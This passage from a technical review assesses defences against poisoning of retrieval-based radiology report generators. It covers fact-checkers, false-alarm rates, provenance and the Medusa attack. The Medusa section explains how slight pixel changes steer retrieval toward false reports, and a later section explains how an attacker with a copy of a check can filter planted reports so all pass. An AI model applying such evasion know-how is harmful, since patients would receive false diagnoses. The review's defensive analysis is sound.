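The choice of training method was not fully independent of the test sets. With the first method, RAD-LINTER was right about only 51% to 59% of pairs in the main test, well below the keyword rules. Cheng and colleagues then chose among other methods using separate data, but they already knew that the first had failed on the tests. They disclose this, and the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain it, but a new test set would give a cleaner result.

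The main test is also narrow. The chosen finding is an enlarged heart or atelectasis in 99 of the 131 groups, an effusion in 16, and a pneumothorax in none. Its score is always either high or low. No pair joins a report with the scores of its own image. A hospital would need that comparison, and Cheng and colleagues name it as the next study.

### Findings and their locations

The nine scores contain no information about location, so RAD-LINTER cannot tell whether an effusion is on the left or the right. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, check the location as well as the finding:

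1. A program converts the report into short statements in a standard form, such as "yes, pulmonary edema, right lung" or "no, vascular congestion, lung". This removes differences in writing style.
2. The checking model receives the X-ray and one of these findings. It judges whether the finding is true and, if so, draws a box around its place on the image.
3. The system compares the box with the location given in the report.

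To train the model, the team made false versions of true findings from radiologists' reports by reversing a finding, moving it to the wrong place or replacing it with another. This produced more than 27 million synthetic examples. A conflict pair is a genuine X-ray with a reversed finding attached, so the model learned from the relevant kind of error.

For each true finding, the training objective is

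loss = −log [ exp(s / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ) ]

Here, s is the cosine similarity between the image and the true finding, and the sum runs over the similarities sⱼ between the image and the false findings. The constant τ controls how much small differences count. The loss falls as the image moves closer to the true finding and further from the false ones. The false findings are meant to be wrong about the image, unlike the other patients' reports used in ordinary training.

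On four collections of chest X-rays, the model classified 90% to 94% of findings correctly, compared with 78% to 84% for an earlier classifier from the same group. The average overlap between the predicted and correct boxes was 0.49 to 0.57, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size have an overlap of 0.5 when they share two-thirds of their area. This much overlap is enough to tell the left lung from the right, but not to outline a small nodule.

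The accuracy is hard to interpret because the data contain far more false findings than true ones. One of the four collections, MS-CXR, has 2,247 real findings and 24,338 synthetic ones. If the synthetic findings are all false and the test set has the same mix, a program that called every finding false would be right 92% of the time, close to the model's 94%. On another collection, VinDr-CXR, the same program would score 73%, so the model's 90% is much more impressive. Mahmood and colleagues do not report separate error rates for true and false findings.

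### The 0.997 concordance

The abstract gives a concordance of 0.997 between the model's error estimates and estimates based on the correct findings. To get this number, the team ran seven report generators and scored each generated report for errors, combining false findings and wrong locations. They calculated each score once with the checking model and once with the correct findings, then averaged the scores for each generator on each of the four collections, which gave 28 pairs of averages.

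The concordance correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers agree:

concordance = 1 − (average squared difference) / [variance of the first set + variance of the second + (difference of the means)²]

The average squared difference between the 28 published pairs is about 0.000086, and the denominator in the concordance formula is about 0.029. These values give a concordance of 0.997, which matches the published figure, so the concordance describes averages over many reports.

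These averages can agree closely even if the checker is often wrong about individual reports. Suppose two reports have true error scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the checker gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true scores and the checker's scores both average 0.5. The concordance is therefore good evidence that the checker can rank report generators by quality, but it does not show how well the checker would pick one false report out of a knowledge base.

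The checker also covers only what the report mentions. It could in principle catch "No pleural effusion" on an X-ray that shows one, but it would miss the effusion if the report never mentioned the pleura. Mahmood and colleagues leave omitted findings to future work, and they did not train the model on severity errors. An earlier version of the work, *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), used the detected errors to correct generated reports and claimed to improve their quality by over 40%.

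### Models that read the image and the report

A simpler approach is to give a vision-language model both the X-ray and the report and ask whether they agree. This could cover any finding, location or degree of severity. But the approach depends on the model using the image, and medical models often follow the text instead.

*CorBenchX* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models on chest X-ray reports with inserted errors. The full dataset has 26,326 such reports, with five types of error: omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusion of left and right, and others such as wrong units. The models had to name the type of error and then correct it. OpenAI's o4-mini was best at naming the type in reports with a single error, with a precision of 0.486 and a recall of 0.506.

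This test only partly measures whether a model can check a report against its image, because a model can find a spelling mistake without looking at the X-ray, and spelling mistakes make up almost a quarter of the errors. The models received only faulty reports, so the results don't show how often they would flag a correct one. Additional training raised the precision of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 38.3%, but the model may have learned to recognize traces left by inserting the errors, as the report-only model in the first RAD-LINTER test seems to have done.

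Scores for whole corrected reports overstate how well a model corrects errors, because most of each report was correct from the start and a model could score well by copying it. When Zou and colleagues compared o4-mini's corrections with the original reports, the model scored 0.853 on a measure of shared wording for whole reports, but only 0.386 for the altered sentences alone.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models use the image. Part of the test is 696 questions about whether a report sentence describes the X-ray. The sentences come from a dataset made with *ReXErr* (2024), a method designed with radiologists for inserting plausible errors. In 576 of the questions, the sentence contains an error, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time. The published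 totals imply that Qwen3-VL-32B answered about 73% of these questions correctly and MedGemma-1.5-4B about 34%.

The team also asked whether particular findings were present and then swapped the X-rays. A correct answer should change if the new X-ray has the opposite label for the finding, and stay the same if the label is the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

| System | Opposite label | Same label |
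|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 | 0 |
| Image classifier without a language model | 59.5 | 17.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. The three models that made some use of the image still repeated about half of their correct answers when the X-ray showed the opposite. A checker that behaves like this would often pass a false report because it would give the same verdict with almost any X-ray.

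The image classifier, a simple program built on a pretrained image encoder, followed the image best. This supports RAD-LINTER's design, in which one program reads the image and another reads the text. But the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings, was only 68.5%. If a checker combined such a classifier with a text reader that was right 98.5% of the time, and their errors were independent, it would be right about 68% of the time. RAD-LINTER uses a different classifier and ignores middling scores, so it might do better, but its image reader probably causes more errors than its text reader.

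Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists answer the questions for a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists were correct on about 86% and 82% of the cases, compared with between 50% and 73% for the systems.

### False edits to CT reports

Newer general-purpose models have done better on another kind of scan. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) used abdominal CT scans from an emergency department, where trainees write preliminary reports that senior radiologists later revise. A model receives the scan, the preliminary report and a suggested edit, and labels the edit as agree, partly agree or disagree. Nearly all the real edits were correct, so the team added false ones, which GPT-5.2 wrote by making plausible changes to valid statements. A radiologist confirmed that these edits were wrong.

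Sun and colleagues report accuracy on the real edits and on the mixed set, so readers can calculate the accuracy on the 121 false edits in the test set. The table shows the results when the models received 20 slices of each scan.

| Model | Real edits judged correctly | False edits judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 48% | 74% |

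Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most edits, while the two other models rejected about three-quarters of the false ones. This matters for attacks such as M3Att, in which a language model also writes plausible false statements. But the two models also misjudged a third to a half of the real edits, so they may have been more likely to reject any edit rather than better at reading the scan. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro did so much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on false edits that later models may improve further.

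The study has no control in which models receive only the text. Some false edits may contradict the preliminary report, and a model could reject those without using the image. A planted report would not come with a correct preliminary report for comparison.

### Hallucination detectors

Other programs look for false statements in reports generated by an AI system. *RadFlag* (2024) has the system write several versions of the report with some randomness, and flags statements that the other versions do not support. The idea is that a model repeats statements it is confident about more consistently than ones it makes up. In a test on 208 reports, the 57 it flagged contained 4.2 hallucinations on average, compared with 1.9 in the 151 it accepted.

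RadFlag compares texts with texts, so it could easily miss an error that comes from the knowledge base. If the retrieved report wrongly states "No pleural effusion", the generator may repeat that in every version, which would make the false statement look well supported. RadFlag also cannot check a stored pair, because the generator did not produce the stored report from the stored image.

*ReXTrust* (2024) examines the generator's internal states as it writes a report and estimates whether each finding is a hallucination. This requires access to those states, which a hospital using a commercial system may not have. It also relies on the states to reveal the error, and they may look quite different when the model copies a false finding from a retrieved report than when it invents one, which neither experiment tested.

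### Encoders trained on altered reports

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (Sheshappanavar, 2025) notes that encoders handle denials poorly partly because opposite statements share most of their words and structure. One remedy is to take each image's true report, make a copy with a single clinical detail changed, and train the encoder to place the image near the true version and away from the altered one. Because the rest of the text is identical, the encoder can tell the two reports apart only by representing that detail.

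In the earlier toy example, the vectors for an X-ray with an effusion, (6, 6, 1), and a report that denied it, (6, 6, −1), had a cosine of 0.97. The third number represents the abnormality. If training enlarges it so that the vectors become (6, 6, 6) and (6, 6, −6), their cosine falls to (36 + 36 − 36)/108, or 0.33. A similarity filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would then discard the pair.

*Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) applies this idea to chest X-rays, with negated statements as the false alternatives. It also introduces CXR-Align, which tests whether an encoder scores the correct report higher than one with an inserted negation. The model did worse than average when the inserted sentence was "The heart size is normal". That sentence denies an enlarged heart without using the word "no", so an encoder that has only learned to detect "no" would miss it.

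In *CT-based AI system for quantitative and integrated management*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) alter more than negation. They trained an encoder on chest CT scans and reports for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung injury. They altered reports by changing only the disease, its location, distribution or severity, or the texture of the affected lung. M3Att makes some of the same kinds of changes.

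The resulting system can identify the syndrome with an AUC of 0.87 and estimate how well the patient's blood takes up oxygen. But Chu and colleagues built it for diagnosis and treatment, and these results do not show whether it can distinguish a true report from an altered one. The scores also reflect several other changes to the training.

*Extracting and Encoding* (2024) trains a text-only encoder to place radiology sentences close together when they agree and far apart when they contradict each other. In a test with 336 agreeing and 424 contradictory sentence pairs, versions trained this way clearly outperformed the other encoders tested. Such an encoder could compare a stored report with a trustworthy second report on the same image, but it cannot compare the report with the image itself.

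All these encoders learn from changes their developers thought of, so one trained only on negation may still miss a change from "massive" to "moderate". One false sentence among many true ones also has little effect when the encoder compares a full report with the image. Mahmood and colleagues avoid this second problem by comparing the image with one short finding at a time.

### The image-text entailment score

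In the guidelines at the end of MedThreatRAG, Zuo and colleagues recommend that a system calculate an image-text entailment score for each new pair and drop highly contradictory pairs. They don't name a model to calculate the score or set a cut-off for dropping pairs.

The term comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. The sentence "Small left pleural effusion" entails "There is a pleural effusion", contradicts "No pleural effusion" and is neutral toward "The heart is enlarged". *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) adapted the task to radiology with six rules for labelling pairs of sentences. For example, one sentence entails another if the two are similar enough, the second mentions no finding or body part that the first lacks, and both are negated or neither is.

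An image-text version replaces the first sentence with the X-ray. RAD-LINTER's table of verdicts is already a crude form of this, in which a high score contradicts a denial, a low score contradicts an affirmation, and a score in between is neutral.

A working version would also have to combine the scores for individual statements into one score for the report. Suppose a report has ten statements, and the checker gives the false one a contradiction score of 0.90 and each of the others 0.02. The average is only 0.11, so the error could be missed, while the maximum is 0.90. The maximum is better for catching a single reversed finding, but it also means that one mistake by the checker can cause a correct report to be flagged.

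The guidelines also recommend checking new texts against medical ontologies, which are structured lists of medical terms and their relations. This could catch a report that makes no medical sense, but not a routine sentence that misdescribes the image.

### Tests on planted pairs

No published study appears to have tested a finding-level checker on pairs deliberately planted in a medical knowledge base. Zuo and colleagues tested no defence, and Yang and colleagues tested only simple filters. The tests of RAD-LINTER, phrase-grounded fact-checking and the vision-language models all use mismatches that researchers made, but none includes images altered to influence retrieval or text written to get past a check.

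Outside medicine, *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) tests defences on tampered evidence. Its dataset, QIMG-7, contains factual questions with clean and tampered versions of both texts and images, and covers seven kinds of attack on the images. The proposed defence compares the answers the model would give from its own knowledge, from the retrieved text alone, and from text and images together, then selects one. This protects the answer but leaves the false items in the store.

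The designs do allow some predictions about which changes to a report each checker could flag, including those that M3Att makes.

| Change to the report | RAD-LINTER | Phrase-grounded fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a visible finding | Can flag it if the score is high | Can flag it |
| Adds a finding | Can flag it if the score is low | Can flag it |
| Gives the wrong side | Cannot flag it | Can flag it |
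| Replaces one diagnosis with another | Can flag it if the finding is among the nine | Can flag it if the replacement is a visible finding |
| Calls a massive effusion moderate | Cannot flag it | Not trained to flag it |
| Postpones a follow-up scan | Cannot flag it | Cannot flag it |

A vision-language model could in principle catch the change in severity too, but not a change in follow-up advice that depends on facts outside the image. In both of M3Att's published examples, the false report describes a normal heart as mildly enlarged. RAD-LINTER should flag this if the classifier scores the heart at 0.2 or less. If the heart is near the upper limit of normal, the score could easily fall between the cut-offs, and the pair would pass.

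## Would these checks stop an attack in a working hospital?

An image-report check would probably remove many crude contradictory pairs from a hospital's knowledge base, but an attacker who knew how the check worked could get around it. The check would also flag far more genuine pairs than planted ones, because planted pairs are rare and genuine reports often disagree with their images. Checking the stored pairs also wouldn't detect an attack that alters only the new patient's X-ray.

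### Three places for a check

A hospital can run a check when a pair enters the knowledge base, when the system retrieves the pair, or when the new report is ready.

A check at entry compares each image with its own report. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the hospital can use a slow program and have a radiologist look at doubtful pairs. Removing a conflict pair then keeps it from affecting any later patient's report. But a check at entry misses a pair that someone changes afterwards, and it cannot stop the system from retrieving a report that is correct for its own image but wrong for the new patient.

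At retrieval, the system can make the same comparison for the few pairs it has just found, which covers pairs added before the hospital had a check. This adds little protection against pairs that were checked at entry, because a pair that passed once will normally pass the same program again. The system can also compare the retrieved reports with the new patient's X-ray, which could catch a bad match before it reaches the generator. These checks have to be automatic, since a radiologist who had to approve every retrieved case would save little time.

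A check can compare the finished report with the patient's own X-ray. This can catch a false finding whether it came from a conflict pair, a bad match or the generator. But the check doesn't show which one caused the error, so a planted pair would stay in the knowledge base and could affect the next patient.

| Problem | Check at entry | Check at retrieval | Check of the new report |
|---|---|---|---|
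| Conflict pair | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch the error if the generator repeats it |
| Pair changed after entry | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch the error if the generator repeats it |
| Bad match | Misses it | Can catch it by using the patient's X-ray | Can catch the error if the generator repeats it |
| Generator's own mistake | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Altered X-ray of the new patient | Misses it | Can catch it by using the patient's X-ray, unless the alteration misleads the checker | Can catch it, unless the alteration misleads the checker |

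### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose, for illustration, that a knowledge base holds 100,000 pairs, an attacker planted 100 of them, and a check correctly classifies 98.5% of both planted and genuine pairs. The check would flag about 99 of the planted pairs and 1.5% of the 99,900 genuine ones, or about 1,499, so only about 6% of the flagged pairs would be planted.

The 98.5% is RAD-LINTER's accuracy in its main test, where half of the pairs were inconsistent. With that mix, almost every flag would be right. In the example, only one pair in a thousand is planted, so even a small error rate on genuine pairs produces more flags than the attack does. In general,

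share of flags that are real = (planted × d) / (planted × d + genuine × f)

where d is the share of planted pairs that the check flags and f is the share of genuine pairs that it flags. The result depends heavily on f, as the table shows for the same 100,000 pairs.

| Assumed performance | Planted pairs flagged | Genuine pairs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% right on both kinds | 99 | 1,499 | 6% |
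| RAD-LINTER's separate rates in its main test | 98 | 599 | 14% |
| RAD-LINTER's accuracy in its second test, for both kinds | 93 | 6,593 | 1.4% |

The separate rates come from Cheng and colleagues, who found that RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of inconsistent pairs and 0.6% of consistent ones. None of these rates was measured on images paired with their own reports, so all three rows are guesses about what would happen in a real hospital.

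A high share of false flags is less of a problem here than it would be for a bedside alarm, because the hospital could delete every flagged pair. In the example, it would lose only 1.5% of its genuine cases, which seems worthwhile unless those cases are mostly patients with unusual diseases.

False alarms are also less of a problem when the check runs at retrieval. The pairs that Yang and colleagues planted made up less than 1% of the knowledge base, but one of them was the top result for about a third of queries on IU X-ray with CLIP. If a check were right about 98.5% of the top results for all queries, about 97% of its flags would be correct. Many flags would be for the same few pairs, so a hospital could first review the flagged pairs that the system retrieves most often.

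### A check on 25,104 signed reports

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a test in a working hospital. The researchers ran a commercial program on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands, along with the reports that radiologists had already signed. The program looked for abnormalities in each image, extracted the findings from the report, and flagged any that appeared in the image but not in the report. The study aimed to catch radiologists' oversights and included no deliberately planted contradictions.

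The program flagged 5,289 cases, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed them and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these: 25 lung nodules or masses, 6 pneumothoraces and 4 consolidations. About one flagged case in 150 therefore contained a confirmed, relevant error. The program may have been right about some of the others, because the reviewers also dismissed findings that would not have changed the patient's care.

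Many reports had too little detail for the program to compare. In a random sample of 529 flagged reports, 17.8% used general phrases such as "known extensive disease" without listing each finding. Of the 12 cases that the hospitals' radiologists rejected, 7 had no definite abnormality, 3 showed something already known and unchanged from earlier scans, and 2 were not clinically relevant.

If a check flagged genuine pairs at this rate, it would flag about 21,000 of them in the 100,000-pair example. Even if it caught all 100 planted pairs, they would make up only about 0.5% of the pairs it flagged. Deleting the flagged pairs would remove about a fifth of the hospital's cases. It might also remove a larger share of sick patients' cases, since the program flagged 24.6% of cases at the cancer centre and 20.1% at the general hospital.

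The vendor's radiologist reviewed each flagged case in about three seconds on average, because most of the flags were obviously wrong. At that speed, reviewing the roughly 1,600 flags in the first example would take 80 minutes. But three seconds is probably too short to notice a planted report that describes a normal heart as mildly enlarged.

The 21.1% covers only one kind of disagreement, since the program did not look for findings that were in the report but not in the image. Pleural effusion could not trigger a flag either. Topff and colleagues also excluded X-rays taken from front to back, as bedside ones usually are. A check for conflict pairs would have to cover all of these.

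*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports that another commercial program disagreed with radiology reports for 13.2% of 3,113 people who had a screening X-ray. In most of these cases, the program found an abnormality and the radiologist did not. People in a screening group are mostly healthy, so disagreements are probably more common in a hospital.

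### Why honest reports disagree with their images

Better software would remove some of these flags but not all, because a radiologist often knows things that the stored image does not show, such as how a finding has changed. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (2023) found that about 40% of MIMIC-CXR reports describe how a finding has progressed, and that 67% of the patients have at least two studies. A program with only the current X-ray cannot confirm a statement like "Effusion has decreased", even if it is true.

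The radiologist may also have used another view. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023) notes that some signs are easier to see from the side than from the front. If the knowledge base stores only the frontal image, a correct report may mention something that is hard to see in that image.

In *VisualCheXbert*, five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-ray studies from the images alone, and another radiologist labelled them from the reports alone. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) averaged between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain findings. For pleural effusion, it was between 0.51 and 0.61.

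In 65 of the 500 studies, the report described an effusion that the five radiologists who read the images did not find. A check whose findings matched theirs exactly would flag all 65. Many of these reports called the effusion "decreased" or "trace residual" because the radiologist who wrote the report had compared the image with an earlier one. In 49 studies, the report described fluid in the lungs that the five radiologists did not find.

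The opposite disagreement was also common, with image readers finding an enlarged heart in 101 studies where the report labels did not include one. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and their radiologists often mention an enlarged heart only if something has changed. RAD-LINTER would label this an omission if the classifier gave the heart a high score.

The instructions caused some of the disagreement. The person labelling the reports had only the impression section, and left a general category such as lung opacity blank when a more specific one applied. A check that uses the full report should do better. But *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found similar disagreement on a much simpler question, whether anything was abnormal at all. In 1,000 studies, most chosen because the report mentioned a finding, 239 reports counted as normal although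 the image readers saw an abnormality, and 194 counted as abnormal although the readers saw none.

Some reports are simply wrong. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday rate of errors and discrepancies at 3% to 5% of studies. At that rate, a knowledge base of 100,000 pairs would contain 3,000 to 5,000 such reports, 30 to 50 times as many as the attacker planted in the example. Not all of them would contradict the image, but a hospital would want to know about those that did.

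Staff also file images under the wrong patient. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a rate of 0.075% of radiographs at one hospital and another study's estimate of 0.002% for near misses. At the higher rate, 100,000 pairs would include 75 misfiled ones, almost as many as the planted pairs. Flagging a misfiled pair would be a false alarm about an attack but would still identify a real error.

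Other software could help find misfiled images by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a program to tell whether two frontal chest X-rays show the same person, and it was right 95.55% of the time. At that accuracy it would wrongly flag thousands of images in 100,000, and it could not detect a conflict pair in which the image belongs to the right patient and only the text is false.

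### Severity and follow-up advice

The false-alarm example assumes that the check detects every planted pair. Judging by RAD-LINTER's design, a check limited to whether nine findings are present would miss M3Att's changes to severity and follow-up advice.

Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 planted reports add or deny one of the nine findings, and the other 60 change only the severity or the follow-up advice. The check would catch 39 of the 40 and flag perhaps one of the 60 by accident. It would stop 40% of the planted reports rather than 98.5%, with the same 1,499 false alarms. An attacker who knew about the nine findings could limit the planted reports to changes the check can't detect.

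A hospital could try to extend the check to severity, but comparing more details will also turn up more disagreements that have nothing to do with an attack. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared software findings with radiology reports on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in 650 scans. The two differed in at least one respect in 546 scans (84%), so a security check that strict would flag most of the knowledge base. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two cases.

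The side of the body is probably a better detail to add. There are only two sides, and *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* notes that confusing them can lead to surgery on the wrong one. Mahmood and colleagues' phrase-grounded checker already compares locations.

The simplest protection against attacks on follow-up advice may be to remove that advice from the stored reports, because advice for one patient is a poor guide to what another needs. Park and colleagues already leave comparisons with earlier scans out of their stored phrases. Removing both would give the check fewer statements that it cannot verify, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on false alarms.

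### Medusa

Medusa, which Shang and colleagues published in November 2025, attacks the system without adding anything to the knowledge base. The attacker slightly changes the brightness of pixels in a new patient's X-ray so that the system retrieves reports on a disease the patient does not have. These reports are genuine and correctly describe other patients, so screening the stored material finds nothing wrong, however good the check is.

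Medusa reverses the usual training of the encoders. It moves the image's embedding towards a group of false reports and away from the true one, while limiting how much any pixel can change. The attacker does not need access to the hospital's retriever, because Medusa tunes the change on several other encoders. It favours changes that affect all of them in the same way, since these may affect the retriever similarly.

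Shang and colleagues suggest that someone might alter an X-ray to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis and claim compensation or insurance money. The attacker has to do so before the system receives the image. This would be easy on a service where patients upload their own images, but harder in a hospital where images go straight from the scanner to the archive.

The team tested Medusa on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that the system had classified as normal. For one task, the knowledge base held 1,000 reports of pneumonia and 1,000 normal ones. The system retrieved five reports and passed them to the generator with the altered image. The attack counted as successful if DeepSeek, a language model, classified the generated report as describing pneumonia. Its labels matched those of medically trained annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports.

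The table gives success rates in percent with LLaVA-Med as the generator. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2 allows a change of less than 1% of the range.

| Largest change per pixel | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 14 | 48 |
| 4 | 95 | 35 | 53 |
| 8 | 98 | 63 | 66 |
| 16 | 98 | 57 | 76 |
| 32 | 99 | 87 | 93 |

When the changes were small, the attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. With PMC-CLIP, Medusa nearly always worked, and so did two older attacks adapted for comparison. PMC-CLIP may be so unstable that almost any small change alters its results, but the experiment did not test this with random noise. MONET was much more resistant to small changes. With a limit of 8, Medusa succeeded 63% of the time against MONET, and the older attacks only 2%.

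Results on a second task, diagnosing fluid in the lungs, were similar but slightly lower. The abstract reports an average success rate of over 90% with suitable settings. The tables support this only for pneumonia reports from LLaVA-Med with the largest allowed change, where the average over the three retrievers is 93%. With the same limit, the other three combinations of task and generator average 82% to 83%.

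Some of the reports produced by successful attacks would look odd to a radiologist. One describes pneumonia in both lungs and then states that the lungs are clear. Another reports no pleural effusion and later describes effusions on both sides as "decreased in size". A program that only checked the text for contradictions might catch reports like these, even if the image had misled every other part of the system.

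### Cleaning the image

Shang and colleagues tried four defences that process the X-ray before the system uses it, to try to destroy the attacker's changes. The table shows how often Medusa still produced a false pneumonia report.

| Defence | What it does | LLaVA-Med | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size at random and adds a border | 52% | 51% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Uses fewer brightness levels | 55% | 51% |
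| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with a trained program | 57% | 44% |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with an image generator | 43% | 39% |

DiffPure was the most effective defence, but about four in ten attacks still succeeded against it. The paper does not state which retriever or limit on pixel changes these figures refer to, so readers cannot calculate how much each defence helped. With a limit of 8 and no defence, an average of 76% of attacks succeeded against LLaVA-Med and 70% against LLaVA across the three retrievers. If the team used those settings, the defences prevented between a quarter and almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

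The team also did not report what cleaning does to ordinary X-rays. Cleaning could remove a small nodule or a faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung along with the attacker's changes. A hospital would need to measure this effect before using any of these defences on every patient.

### Would an independent classifier be fooled too?

Comparing the new report with the patient's X-ray is the useful check against Medusa. If an image classifier still gives the altered X-ray a low pneumonia score, a checker like RAD-LINTER can flag the report. Shang and colleagues did not test this, so their results are only indirect evidence.

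With a limit of 2, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with PMC-CLIP but only 14% with MONET, so a small change that misleads one model may have little effect on another. A checking classifier trained separately, on other images and for a different task, could be at least as hard to mislead as MONET. The hospital would lose this advantage if it used the same encoder for retrieval and checking.

However, Medusa is designed to mislead models the attacker has never seen, and with large changes it usually did. Tuning on more varied encoders helped. Adding a general-purpose encoder, along with the term that favours changes with the same effect on every encoder, raised success against BiomedCLIP from 55% to 66%. An attacker who expected a classifier could add a similar classifier to the tuning set.

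RAD-LINTER's cut-offs would make this attacker's task easier. Raising the classifier's pneumonia score from 0.1 to 0.3 would prevent a flag, because the lower cut-off is 0.2. The score would not have to be high enough to indicate pneumonia. A hospital could flag scores below 0.4 instead, but it would then get more false alarms on genuine reports.

An independent classifier is therefore worth having, but it is probably better at catching conflict pairs with unaltered X-rays than at catching Medusa, which alters the image. A provenance record showing that the image came unchanged from the scanner would address the alteration more directly.

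### An attacker who knows the check

Tests on randomly chosen errors overstate how well a check would do against an attacker who can run it. If a check catches 98.5% of false reports, an attacker with a copy of it could prepare about 6,700 false reports, discard the ones it flags, and plant the remaining 100, all of which would pass. A language model can write that many reports quickly. Getting a copy of a check may not be difficult, since Cheng and colleagues plan to release RAD-LINTER's trained model. Edemacu and Shokri's attack already selects captions in this way to pass a similarity filter.

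Keeping the check secret would help only for a while, because an attacker who can add cases might learn how it works by seeing which ones the hospital rejects. A fair test should therefore give the attackers a copy of the check, or at least a similar program, and let them choose the X-rays, the wording and the type of error. The researchers should set the cut-offs before seeing the attacks and not change them afterwards.

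The test also needs genuine image-report pairs in realistic numbers. These should include bedside X-rays, reports that refer to earlier scans, and patients from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Researchers should report separately how many planted and genuine pairs the check flags, since a single accuracy figure can hide thousands of false alarms. Radiologists would have to review samples of both the flagged and the unflagged pairs to determine whether the classifier or the report was wrong.

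The team should test false reports and altered X-rays separately, as with the similarity filter. For attacks like Medusa, it would also need to test random changes of the same size, and to run the attack both with and without the attackers tuning it against the classifier.

The most important measurement is how many false findings reach the radiologist in new reports, with and without the check. A check might remove 90% of the planted pairs and still do little good if the system retrieves the remaining 10% for most patients.

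## How could false pairs enter a clinical collection, and what can provenance records prevent?

False pairs could enter a clinical knowledge base through a public dataset, a shared teaching collection, an automated import, an employee or a compromised imaging archive. A provenance record shows where a pair came from, who added or changed it, and when. A record with digital signatures can reveal that someone swapped a report after the radiologist signed it, but not that the report was already false when it was signed.

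### Routes into the knowledge base

*Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) notes that changing a medical system's existing training data may be difficult or even impossible, while adding new samples may be fairly easy. The same is probably true of a knowledge base, and MedThreatRAG's attacker only adds pairs. How easily an attacker can add them depends mostly on where the hospital gets its cases.

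A hospital that starts from a public dataset has to trust both the publisher and whoever supplied its copy. Altering the official copy of MIMIC-CXR would be hard, but anyone can download IU X-ray, change some reports and put the result online under the same name. A developer in a hurry might use the altered copy. Developers can guard against this by downloading from the original publisher and, where the publisher lists checksums, comparing them with those of the downloaded files.

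Teaching files are collections of instructive cases that radiologists share with colleagues and students. They would be useful in a knowledge base because they include rare diseases. But many people contribute to them, often with ordinary picture files that lack the technical data a scanner records, so it can be hard to trace a case to its source later.

An automated import copies new cases from the hospital's own systems. Outsiders cannot contribute, but anyone who can change the image archive or the reporting system can indirectly change the knowledge base.

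Employees may be able to add false pairs using the access their jobs already give them. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among those who can add data as part of their ordinary work. In the studies they reviewed, 100 to 500 false samples were enough to corrupt a model during training, and one insider could add that many over weeks or months. In a retrieval system, by contrast, a planted pair matters only if the system retrieves it. But M3Att's poison rate of less than 1% would mean fewer than 100 pairs in a collection of 10,000, which one employee could plausibly add. It is much less plausible that one employee could add the 1,800 or more that MedThreatRAG's rates would require.

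Someone who controls the archive can harm a chosen patient directly by altering that patient's scan. Poisoning the knowledge base makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect many future patients, or who can contribute cases but cannot reach the live archive. Hospitals that accept outside cases therefore have the most reason to worry about poisoning.

### A test in a hospital

Imaging archives have often been poorly protected. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) reports finding 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers reachable from the internet. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) cites surveys from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of exposed archives, with the number rising over time. These counts are old, and an exposed server does not always let a stranger change its contents.

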